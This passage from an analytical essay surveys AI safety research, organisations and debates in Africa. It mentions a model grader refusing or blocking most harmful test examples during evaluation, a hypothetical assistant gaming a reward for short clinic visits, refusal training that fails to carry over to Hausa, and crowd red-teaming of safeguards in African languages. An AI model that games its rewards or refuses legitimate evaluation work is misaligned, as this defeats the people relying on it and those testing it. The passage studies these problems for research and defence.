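| System-theoretic process analysis | Map how people, machines and regulators control a system, and look for ways they could lose control | Weak states |
| Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods and take account of local culture and disputes | Areas in conflict |

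In the elicitation, AI specialists, possibly foreign, would estimate what a model can do, while local health officials and conflict analysts would estimate the effects of someone using it that way. The system-theoretic method suits places with an unreliable power supply. For example, if an AI agent is safe only while a supervisor is watching, and the supervisor's connection fails every afternoon, its designers should make it stop by itself when the connection drops.

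The first two methods are recommended partly because researchers can use them "at minimal cost without scientific rigor." A small group in Lilongwe could begin next week, but it would end up with a set of plausible stories and little idea of how likely each one was.

### Misalignment in Lagos and London

In the incitement pathway, people misuse a model that does what they ask. Ireri and colleagues also consider whether Africa could produce its own kind of misalignment, and conclude that it probably could not.

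Ireri and colleagues divide machine learning into three parts. The first is optimisation, the process of adjusting a model until it scores well on some measure. The mathematics is the same everywhere, so a model that has learned to exploit a loophole in its score will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London." The second is the design of the model, and African developers use the same designs as everyone else. The third is data, where Africa does differ, because most training data poorly represents its languages, values and living conditions. But the researchers regard African data as part of a wider range of human behaviour that overlaps with Western data. They treat a model's failure on African data as a case of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it.

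Suppose developers train an assistant to manage a clinic's appointments and reward it for short visits, because in their data a short visit usually means the patient got what she needed. In a clinic that has run out of medicine, visits are also short, because patients leave with nothing. The assistant's score goes up while care gets worse. The fault existed before the shortage and would also appear in a British hospital during a strike.

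If this is right, Northern laboratories have a selfish reason to pay for African tests, which could find faults that would later hurt people elsewhere. The case for a separate African science of misalignment would also be weaker, although Africans would still have to decide what a well-aligned model should do. A program that pools its raters and ignores the few from Ghana could harm any minority in the same way, but only Ghanaians can say which answer they wanted.

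Ireri and colleagues argue for this conclusion but ran no experiments to test it. It also depends on how generally one describes a failure. Almost every failure is universal if it is described as a model encountering conditions absent from its training data, but a failure described as a model misreading a Twi proverb as a threat is local, and finding it will take someone who speaks Twi.

### Whether "safety" can cover every harm

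A definition that includes deepfakes, call-centre jobs and electronic waste is little help in deciding what to do first. Under the white paper's definition, an African safety institute with ten employees could test whether a model helps people make pathogens, or it could measure the toxins at Agbogbloshie. Both jobs are worth doing, but they need different skills, and an environmental agency would probably do the second better.

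Governments could also take credit for work they had already done. Segun and colleagues report that 36 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and they describe these laws as foundations for AI safety. A minister could cite those numbers to claim that most of the continent was making good progress on AI safety, although the index found relevant activity in only 11 countries.

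Defenders of the broad definition can reply that it isn't an African invention, since its three categories come from the international report. They can also cite Azime and colleagues, who used the white paper and company policies to sort harmful requests into ten categories. One of these, "ethical and moral risk", came from the white paper alone and covers manipulation and deception that may be legal. Three native speakers of each language classified the requests. After speakers of the languages with lower agreement had reviewed their answers, all three agreed on an average of 97% of requests. This suggests that people can apply at least part of the broad definition consistently. The AI models could not do so, and none scored above 60 out of 100. Ethical and systemic risks were among the categories they most often got wrong.

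This is encouraging but not independent support, because Samuel Segun co-authored *AfriGuard* and Grok 3 generated the requests from scenarios built on the same categories. The terms have also begun to change meaning. In the white paper, "systemic risks" are mainly lost jobs and environmental damage, whereas in *AfriGuard* they include sabotaged infrastructure and economic disruption, which are much closer to what Northern safety institutes worry about.

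The definition of severe risk is narrow enough to avoid the problem. A policymaker could use the broad definition to decide which harms deserve attention from some part of government, and an evaluator could use the narrow one to choose what to test before a model's release. But slow harms, which affect many more Africans today, would have no threshold at which anyone had to act.

### Pathways that nobody has tested

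Ireri and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any of their pathways. They also acknowledge that their method, which looks for ways AI could magnify existing dangers, is poorly suited to finding entirely new ones. Even the work on language is at an early stage. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness to help decide which ones future safety tests should include. *AfriGuard* covers at most the first step of the incitement pathway.

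Cost is part of the reason, though perhaps a smaller part than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They write that a project needing 50 million tokens (the word fragments that companies bill by) could cost $6,000 a month, at a minimum of $10 per million. At $10 per million, 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 looks more like the bill for a year. Hardware to run the largest open models is a bigger obstacle, because used equipment costs between $40,000 and $300,000 or more.

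Control over the tests is another obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa. African teams often supplied data, languages and tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and the rules of the test. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models. A team that wanted to test the incitement pathway would itself need to choose the harm, run the model repeatedly and publish whatever it found.

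Safeguards can also interfere with evaluation. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a grader, it rejected or blocked 71% of the harmful examples in African languages, and they dropped it to save money.

Researchers could still test parts of a pathway. They could use the clinics in the Gates Foundation and OpenAI project to compare how many of a model's errors reach patients with and without reliable power. They could also study incitement in past conflicts. Segun and colleagues write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened the war in Tigray, but that war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of the reports they cite is about Facebook's algorithms, which choose what users see but do not generate it. Evidence from Tigray would therefore be more useful for forecasting the dangers of recommendation software than those of frontier AI.

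## The case for joining technical safety research

A few people in Africa already do technical safety work, and some started before anyone had published an African agenda for it. In 2023 Effective Altruism UCT, a student society at the University of Cape Town, ran a workshop at IndabaX South Africa. The society's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* reports that Jonas Kgomo, who had recently founded a small research lab, gave an overview of AI safety in Africa. Zainab Chirwa, a law student who chaired the society, spoke about governance. Benjamin Sturgeon, a former machine learning engineer, introduced the technical research. He had a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, to study how to measure agency in reinforcement learning systems.

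The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports such societies around the world, helped pay for the event. IndabaX gave the society a place on its programme, but that doesn't show how many people there shared the speakers' concerns.

Several of those involved stayed in the field. Kgomo's lab became the Equiano Institute, and Sturgeon became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa. Claude Formanek, whom the society listed alongside the speakers, later managed research for AI Safety South Africa's fellowship while studying for a doctorate at the University of Cape Town.

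### AI Safety South Africa

AI Safety South Africa is a small organisation in Cape Town that trains people for AI safety work and does some research. Its founder, the machine learning engineer Leo Hyams, describes it in his profile on the crowdfunding site Manifund as "focused on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI". Two of its introductory courses had more than 100 participants each.

Its members have also tested what AI agents can do without supervision. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, Hyams led a team of four that completed four tasks for the UK AI Security Institute, which pays outsiders a bounty for new tests. Noah de Nicola and Jaco du Toit presented this kind of work to local enthusiasts at an event listed in AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*.

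Hyams was also lead author of a 2025 workshop paper on "precursors" of long tasks. The idea is that a dangerous ability may depend on simpler ones that appear earlier and take fewer resources to test. For example, an agent must be able to follow a plan for a day before it can run a business alone for a month. If evaluators know which short tasks predict the long one, they can give a warning before agents can do the long one. A small group in Cape Town can do this research because it requires access to a model and a good idea for a test, not the computing power to train a frontier model.

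The organisation's largest recent project was a three-month fellowship in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together without conflict or collusion. It received more than 1,000 applications. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows but, at about $20,500 each, could at first afford only six. Ten eventually took part, and the programme ended in April 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African. The programme may therefore have done more to attract international researchers to Cape Town than to bring Africans into the field.

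One fellow, Omer Abead, designed a test of whether AI agents share private information only when appropriate. For example, an agent booking a clinic appointment may have to decide whether to disclose the patient's HIV status to a pharmacy's agent. Such a mistake would matter in both Khartoum and Zurich. Other fellows worked on more speculative topics, including gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their roles.

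The money comes from Northern funders. According to Manifund, by late 2025 AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation research. The fellowship had another $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. These grants and pledges total $381,000.

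The organisation is still active but may be changing its name. The same description appears on its donation page, *AI Safety South Africa*, and under the heading *Cape Institute for Safe AI*.

### The ILINA Program and groups with less money

The ILINA Program, whose researchers led the work on severe risk, looks for talented people across Africa and trains them for research. It has run a fellowship for junior researchers and a 12-week seminar for undergraduates, held online and in Nairobi. Its published agendas are mostly about law and policy, but some of its projects involve designing and running evaluations.

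In its 2025 agenda, ILINA defined the mission of AI safety as preventing catastrophic or existential risks. One of its research questions was how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of AI that matches or outperforms people at almost every mental task. Critics of the Northern safety agenda dispute the question's premise that these governments ought to be more concerned.

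ILINA's governance agenda for a later fellowship has a different emphasis. In it, ILINA asks for primary data on how AI affects African countries and for tests of misuse in areas such as surveillance and healthcare. It also wants threat models for the Global South, particularly of harms that would not occur without frontier AI. The agenda still lists catastrophe but no longer uses the word "existential".

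The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $369,000 for ILINA, about 1% of that year's round. The donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned of extinction from AI, and the money goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California. ILINA has also asked for donations to pay each junior fellow $12,000, similar to stipends at other existential-risk fellowships, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. ILINA was still active in 2026, when its researchers published their evaluation paper.

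The Equiano Institute has had a harder time. When Kgomo spoke at IndabaX in 2023, the institute was a grassroots AI safety lab that aimed to train young Africans for research on alignment and governance. In his appeal for money on Manifund, *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, he wrote, "We are currently not funded." In a later update, the institute reported that it had run a fellowship, trained United Nations diplomats and helped OpenAI with African languages, but that all its researchers were volunteers. By then it called itself a responsible AI lab.

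The institute was active in August 2025, when the white paper included an author affiliated with it. Kgomo still directs the institute, but the Pulitzer Center's *Jonas Kgomo* describes the institute's subject as AI and technological development in Africa, so alignment seems to have become a smaller part of its work.

AI Safety Zambia is newer and does public education. On 28 June 2026 its two founders held their first "Pie & AI" meetup in Lusaka, in partnership with the community programme of DeepLearning.AI, an American education company. One founder explained how neural networks learn and why chatbots can be convincing but wrong. The other, who had taken part in OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, talked about alignment and governance. The audience raised more everyday concerns. A graphic designer feared that beginners would rely on AI before they had learned the craft, and a teacher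 feared that students would stop thinking critically.

AI Safety East Africa has taught 40 people from six countries, and 22 of them finished the course. Its volunteers say they can't afford to continue the most promising student projects, according to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. Interest in safety seems to have grown faster than funding for jobs in these smaller groups.

### The African Hub in Cape Town

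The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a joint project of the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, opened on 28 September 2025 with a three-year plan. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund it, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. The hub offers places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also plans workshops on red-teaming and a technical AI safety course taught by mathematicians.

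The Hub's main concerns differ from ILINA's. The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists studies of gender-based violence involving AI, small tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and methods for red-teaming systems trained in Africa. Jonathan Shock, the mathematician who leads the Hub's work at UCT, said at the launch that existential risks "are important" but that AI's effects on peace and security in Africa had received far less attention. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports that Shock wanted urgent research on election disinformation, surveillance and jobs.

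Shock also expects African research to be useful elsewhere, because tools that work on the continent's varied data may be more robust. The university's African Compute Initiative is meant to share processors with researchers across the continent, which would remove one practical reason to stay out of technical safety work. The Hub names the Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane as partner networks, so it may reach machine learning researchers who would not join an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk.

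### An alignment tutorial at the Indaba

Michael Mollel, Winnie Mangeni and Innocent Charles gave a tutorial on alignment at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba for people who already knew some deep learning. Their abstract begins with current systems that do well on standard tests but still produce harmful or biased answers. They then introduce the field's main distinction, between outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a model for the right goal, and inner alignment, the problem of getting the model to learn that goal.

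Inner alignment can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour in new conditions. Suppose developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and nearly all their examples are in English. The model might learn to refuse dangerous requests in general, or only requests that contain certain English phrases. Both rules give the same results in training, but a model that learned the second would not refuse a dangerous request in Hausa.

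If a model answers a Hausa prompt with garbled text, it can't write Hausa. If it gives fluent, dangerous instructions that it would have refused to give in English, its ability has carried over to Hausa without its tendency to refuse. An evaluator who speaks Hausa can tell these failures apart, and would be studying both a central problem in Northern safety research and a failure in an African language.

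The tutorial covers three alignment methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, a second program scores the model's answers. Direct preference optimisation skips that program and adjusts the model to make the answers raters preferred more likely. It usually relies on the same mathematical assumption about raters as the first method, so the majority's preferences can still outweigh a minority's. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, so it matters who writes them.

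Mollel and colleagues planned for participants to practise collecting preferences, fine-tuning a model and designing red-teaming exercises. They treated African languages, differing cultural values and local tests as part of the subject. Their list of open problems included scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and superalignment, which is the same challenge with systems more capable than any person.

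A developer in California who can't read Wolof already has a mild version of the oversight problem, since she cannot judge her model's Wolof answers. She can hire a Wolof speaker to check them, but nobody could do the same for a system that surpassed everyone. The tutorial's leaders encouraged participants to contribute to the field, but the abstract does not include their view of how likely such a system is.

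### The Moremi Bio study

Darlington Akogo studied one of the dangers that Northern safety institutes fear most, that a large language model could design biological weapons. In his Moremi Bio study, run without safeguards, he found that such models have significant potential for misuse. He also warned that people with little technical training could get access to them, according to Research ICT Africa.

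A study of this kind has limits. A design on a computer may never become a weapon, because the substance may turn out to be harmless or too difficult to make. A test without safeguards may show more capability than the public can get from a finished product. And an experienced developer's results can't show how much an untrained person would gain. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who had the agent with similar people who had only a search engine.

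Akogo argues that people should act now because the technology is developing quickly and they may not get another chance after a serious attack. Northern safety researchers make the same argument. Scott Timcke, who heard him make it at the 2025 webinar, agreed that Africa must not neglect the danger. But Timcke thought red-teaming and safeguards would not be enough, and wanted African governments and security agencies to coordinate as they would for peacekeeping.

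### The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark

The largest exercise of this kind by number of participants began in March 2026, when the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and Zindi, which hosts data science competitions, invited people to find failures in language models' safeguards in African languages. The exercise had little to do with extinction. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and the organisers kept 4,216 of them, from 307 people.

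The organisers first checked that each entry was complete and used a supported language and model. Then they removed near-duplicates, including those that repeated an idea in another language. Several AI judges scored the rest on a 20-point scale, whose criteria included whether the model had really failed and whether the test was specific to a culture. Finally, a test had to produce the failure reliably when the organisers repeated it.

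A third of the tests are in Swahili and more than a fifth in Hausa. Together with Yoruba (14.1%), Igbo (9.3%), Zulu (6.4%), Afrikaans (3.7%), Amharic (3.3%) and Akan (3.2%), they make up 95% of the total. The largest harm categories are harmful instructions (14.5%), illegal activity (13.0%), misinformation and cybersecurity (9.3% each), unsafe medical advice (7.7%), discrimination (7.0%), violence (6.3%), and hate and harassment (6.1%). None of the main categories is about an AI system that escapes human control, although some harmful instructions could be relevant to a catastrophe.

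The benchmark came out on 29 July 2026 without scores for any model, as Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out. Scores would not show how often ordinary users get unsafe answers, because the organisers kept only the attempts that produced one. If a model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests in Hausa, only the other two could become tests. The organisers also relied on AI judges, and the TrustAI workshop at the 2026 Indaba set out to question how reliable such judges are in African languages. Still, developers will find it harder to say that nobody had looked for unsafe answers, now that they can run thousands of African tests before releasing a product.

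### Concern about catastrophe and borrowed methods

These efforts have taken different things from the Northern safety agenda.

| Effort | Main dangers | What it has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | Global catastrophe from advanced AI | Concern about catastrophe, and methods |
| ILINA Program | Catastrophic and existential risk, with growing attention to African conditions | Concern about catastrophe, and methods |
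| Moremi Bio study | Biological weapons | Concern about catastrophe, and methods |
| Alignment tutorial | Harmful answers now, loss of oversight later | Mostly methods |
| African Hub | Disinformation, surveillance, gender-based violence | Mostly methods |
| Equiano Institute | AI's effects on development and public services | Some methods |
| AI Safety Zambia | Unreliable systems and weak governance | Mostly vocabulary |
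| African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark | Unsafe answers in African languages | Methods |

Apart from Akogo, the people who prioritise catastrophic risk mostly belong to organisations that exist to work on it. Direct statements by machine learning practitioners are rare, but du Toit, who worked on the tests for Britain's institute, writes on his personal website that he is excited by AI's progress and "concerned about the catastrophic risks". He gives this as his reason for wanting to do alignment research.

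Elsewhere, researchers have mostly borrowed methods from safety research. These methods can be useful even to people who reject the fears that inspired them. For example, red-teaming can find faults in a medical chatbot whether or not the tester believes that AI could kill everyone.

The two groups overlap because some people work in both. Shock promotes research on present harms at the Hub, and his university initiative was a partner in the cooperative AI fellowship. AI Safety South Africa invited people in Johannesburg to its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* to work on the harms AI is most likely to cause in Africa, a narrower aim than preventing global catastrophe.

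African officials may want a division of labour. At a February 2026 roundtable that AI Safety South Africa helped run, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI. But he thought the existential threats to Africa were immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

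### The charge of an imported agenda

Critics can make a strong circumstantial case that this work is an imported agenda. Effective altruists organised the 2023 workshop, and Gebru counts effective altruism among the movements that drive the race to build AGI. ILINA's main known donor is a Northern philanthropist who fears extinction from AI. AI Safety South Africa has no known African funder. A $12,000 stipend is about five times Kenya's annual GDP per person, so a graduate in Nairobi could have good financial reasons to work on existential risk even if she doubted its importance.

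Others at the Hub's launch and elsewhere have made parts of this criticism without aiming it at these groups. Julius reports that Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian-American computer scientist and policy specialist who gave the keynote at the launch, said Western approaches dominate mainstream AI safety and often leave out life in the Global South. According to the University of Cape Town, Samuel Segun has warned against copying foreign AI laws because an unenforceable law may give only "the illusion of protection".

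Members of the safety groups accept some of this. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, calls the field a Western conversation whose main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley. The practitioner builds language tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin speakers and teaches AI safety to researchers and policymakers.

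The post answers the charge by arguing that advanced AI will reach Africa whoever studies it, and that if Africans stay out, others will write the rules without them. It argues that a model trained mainly on Western ideas of mental distress is misaligned for West Africans. It also describes how catastrophe could happen without superintelligence, as weak institutions gradually lose the ability to supervise the AI that governments and companies use. The practitioner says most people on the courses had never encountered these ideas and asked why nobody had brought them sooner. That is some evidence of local interest, but people who sign up for a safety course are more likely than others to welcome it.

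In the post, the practitioner also disputes the premise about money, saying that there is almost no funding for this work in Africa and that no more than ten people do it. AI Safety South Africa, ILINA and the Hub together probably have more people than that. Still, the volunteers in East Africa and at Equiano suggest that grants are not the only reason people take part, though some may hope that unpaid work will lead to a paid position.

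Foreign funding is also a poor test of whether an agenda is imported. Canadian and British public money supports the Hub's research on present harms, Google sponsors the Indaba, and American foundations support Nigerian work on sovereignty. If Northern funding discredited ILINA, it would also discredit most African AI research. The ideas behind deep learning also came largely from Northern universities and companies, but nobody at the Indaba seems to regard backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, as a foreign agenda.

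Critics reasonably reply that a researcher who learns backpropagation can use it to study cassava disease, but one who takes a grant to reduce existential risk has accepted someone else's view of which problem matters most. It therefore matters who chooses the question, and in ILINA's case the answer is mixed. Its 2025 agenda repeated Northern concerns, while the later one gave more room to African evidence and policy. Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators with different interests also recommended its 2025 grant. Those in the Main Track recommended $203,000, and those in the Fairness Track recommended $79,000.

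ILINA and AI Safety South Africa would be in a stronger position if African universities or governments paid for some of their work. Northern donors can influence research questions without dictating them, because applicants know what the donors care about. Donors also lose interest, and a group that depends on a few of them might then have to close or change subject.

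## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics of the Northern safety agenda often assume that extinction and present harms compete for a fixed amount of attention. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect this in *AI and the falling sky*. Extinction makes headlines, so people may give it more weight than the evidence deserves and neglect harms that are already happening. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much attention present harms have lost.

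To prove that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms, a critic has to show that present harms get less attention than they would have otherwise. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention isn't enough. The answer could differ for public concern, research, money and the agendas of official bodies, since people can worry about both problems at once, while money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other.

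### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. None had an African sample.

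Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in which some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same style. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

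The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and on one measure in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

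One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and anyone who tests that many will find some effects by chance. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

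Readers have drawn different conclusions from these experiments. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi says only that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, says the claim of distraction "simply is not true." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

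The cautious reading is right, and the experiments were a fairly weak test even for individuals. Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but someone with one free evening to campaign has to choose between them. Participants also read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for years. Nobody knows whether people in Nairobi or Dakar would respond the same way, and if anyone has repeated the experiments there, the results have attracted little notice.

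Talk of extinction may move too few people to draw much attention from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for communications and advocacy groups, so they have a professional interest in which messages work.

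### Research effort

Safety research has grown very fast at leading conferences, and ethics research has not declined. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

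Either side can cite these figures, because ethics fell from 90% to 49% of the two fields' combined output while the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. Neither figure shows how many ethics papers researchers would have written without the boom in safety research.

Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and moved political attention towards existential threats. The paper counts show little research on catastrophe itself, though they don't test the political claim. Of 2,182 safety papers over the six years, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about red-teaming, alignment training or interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Fear of catastrophe may motivate some of that work, but much of it also helps developers control how ordinary chatbots respond.

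Ethics researchers also gave Africa little attention. Only 42 of 4,226 ethics papers, or 1%, were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. If every safety paper from 2025 had been an ethics paper instead, with the same mix of subjects as the existing ones, there would have been about 13 more such papers. The true figure might be higher, because the study assigned each paper one main subject and would probably have classified a paper on bias in Swahili translation under fairness. Even so, a smaller safety field would not by itself bring much more attention to harms in Africa.

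It is also unclear whether AI safety drew researchers away from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. This could mean that safety grew by attracting newcomers. But 51% of authors with at least two papers used terms from both fields, so some may have moved from one to the other.

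The critics have a stronger case about research inside AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to bias. Research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers, compared with 6% of the universities', dealt with risky uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

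Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, but they have no test that separates the two. A company that finds bias in its product has good reason to keep quiet whether or not anyone worries about extinction, because the finding could hurt sales or help someone sue. Whatever its cause, the decline matters to African developers, who build on these companies' models and often can't inspect their training data.

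At the Indaba itself, where so few sessions concern AI safety, talk of extinction has had little chance to displace anything.

### Money

ILINA and AI Safety South Africa, two African groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, together have about $750,000 in known grants and pledges. Without these groups, much of that money would probably not have gone to work on present harms. Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors, gives because he fears extinction, and he might well have funded a similar group in Berkeley if ILINA had not existed.

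Work on extinction risk and work on present harms are more likely to compete for money when they share a funder. The British government funds both AI Safety South Africa's evaluation research and the African Hub's work on present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track recommended money for ILINA that a group working on discrimination might otherwise have received. There is no evidence that either funder turned down an African project on present harms to fund AI safety instead.

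Some American funding for work on present harms increased after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on addressing AI's present harms and on related public interests. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so these figures may reflect earlier plans, but they are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding.

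Any loss to Africans could also fall outside AI, where critics may overlook it and a comparison of safety and ethics grants would miss it. According to Jecker and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favours moving resources from problems such as global poverty to preventing extinction. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why anyone would invest in malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". Effective altruists have given heavily to global health, including in Africa. If their donors stopped funding AI safety, they might spend the money on more nets before they funded research on biased software.

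### Official agendas

Concern about extinction did reach senior politicians in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. At the Bletchley summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness.

Other official bodies also addressed present harms. In the same week, President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the dangers of powerful models. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords thought catastrophe was less likely but did not rule it out.

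In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres argued that if countries agree on how to test AI, measure its risks and assign responsibility, safety will travel with the technology. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She says the organisers framed the safety session around interoperability, or making national rules compatible, so the discussion never got to defining safety.

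Scientists at the session warned about deceptive models, while most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards. A South African participant demanded rules that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when a few countries own the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

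Present harms did come up in Geneva, where the UN's scientific panel presented a preliminary report. It found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, and it included the medical translation errors. Judging by Orembo's account, the decision to discuss compatibility narrowed the session more than talk of extinction did. But she is one critic describing a large meeting, and other participants may remember it differently.

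The safety institutes are a better example of an agenda centred on advanced AI. Orembo fairly says that they mostly study what she calls model risks, though their joint exercises have also covered Swahili and fraud. This emphasis does not prove that concern about extinction drew attention from present harms, because governments created the institutes to study model risks. Without the fear of catastrophe, the same officials might have worked on discrimination, or the institutes might not exist.

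Silva points out that most of the companies' own safety rules set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. Under most of these rules, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger safeguards. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia's rules require an ethics committee to review cases of unlawful discrimination at scale.

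Fear of extinction may also affect which experts governments consult. In a Nature editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the institute's director, Amba Kak, says that letters from industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". This seems the most plausible of the four kinds of displacement, but nobody has compared lists of invited experts to see who was dropped.

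| What extinction might displace | Evidence so far | Data that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Little support in Britain and the United States, and no known test in Africa | The same experiment in several African countries, with a choice between two petitions |
| Research effort | No overall decline in ethics, but less work on bias at leading companies | Researchers' career histories, and the size of company bias teams before and after 2023 |
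| Money | No clear support, and African records are patchy | Donors' grants to African groups since 2020, including rejected applications and spending on global health |
| Official agendas | Strong emphasis on frontier dangers at safety institutes, with no proof that other work lost out | Budgets, meeting agendas and lists of invited experts before and after Bletchley |

### Enthusiasm for development

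African governments may neglect AI's harms for reasons largely unrelated to concern about extinction. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that officials are so eager for economic growth from AI that they pay comparatively little attention to safety. They quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, in their epigraph: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African countries and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union, and rated each by hand for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and detail of its plans. All 14 got the top rating for development. Nigeria's, for example, links AI to the country's ambition to build a trillion-dollar economy.

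Eight of the 14 strategies scored medium or above on safety, which is better than Iluobe and Selvan's argument suggests. Their evidence is stronger on which dangers governments mention. They distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers harms from existing systems, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy and advanced AI with goals at odds with human welfare. Governments wrote overwhelmingly about proximate safety, including disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

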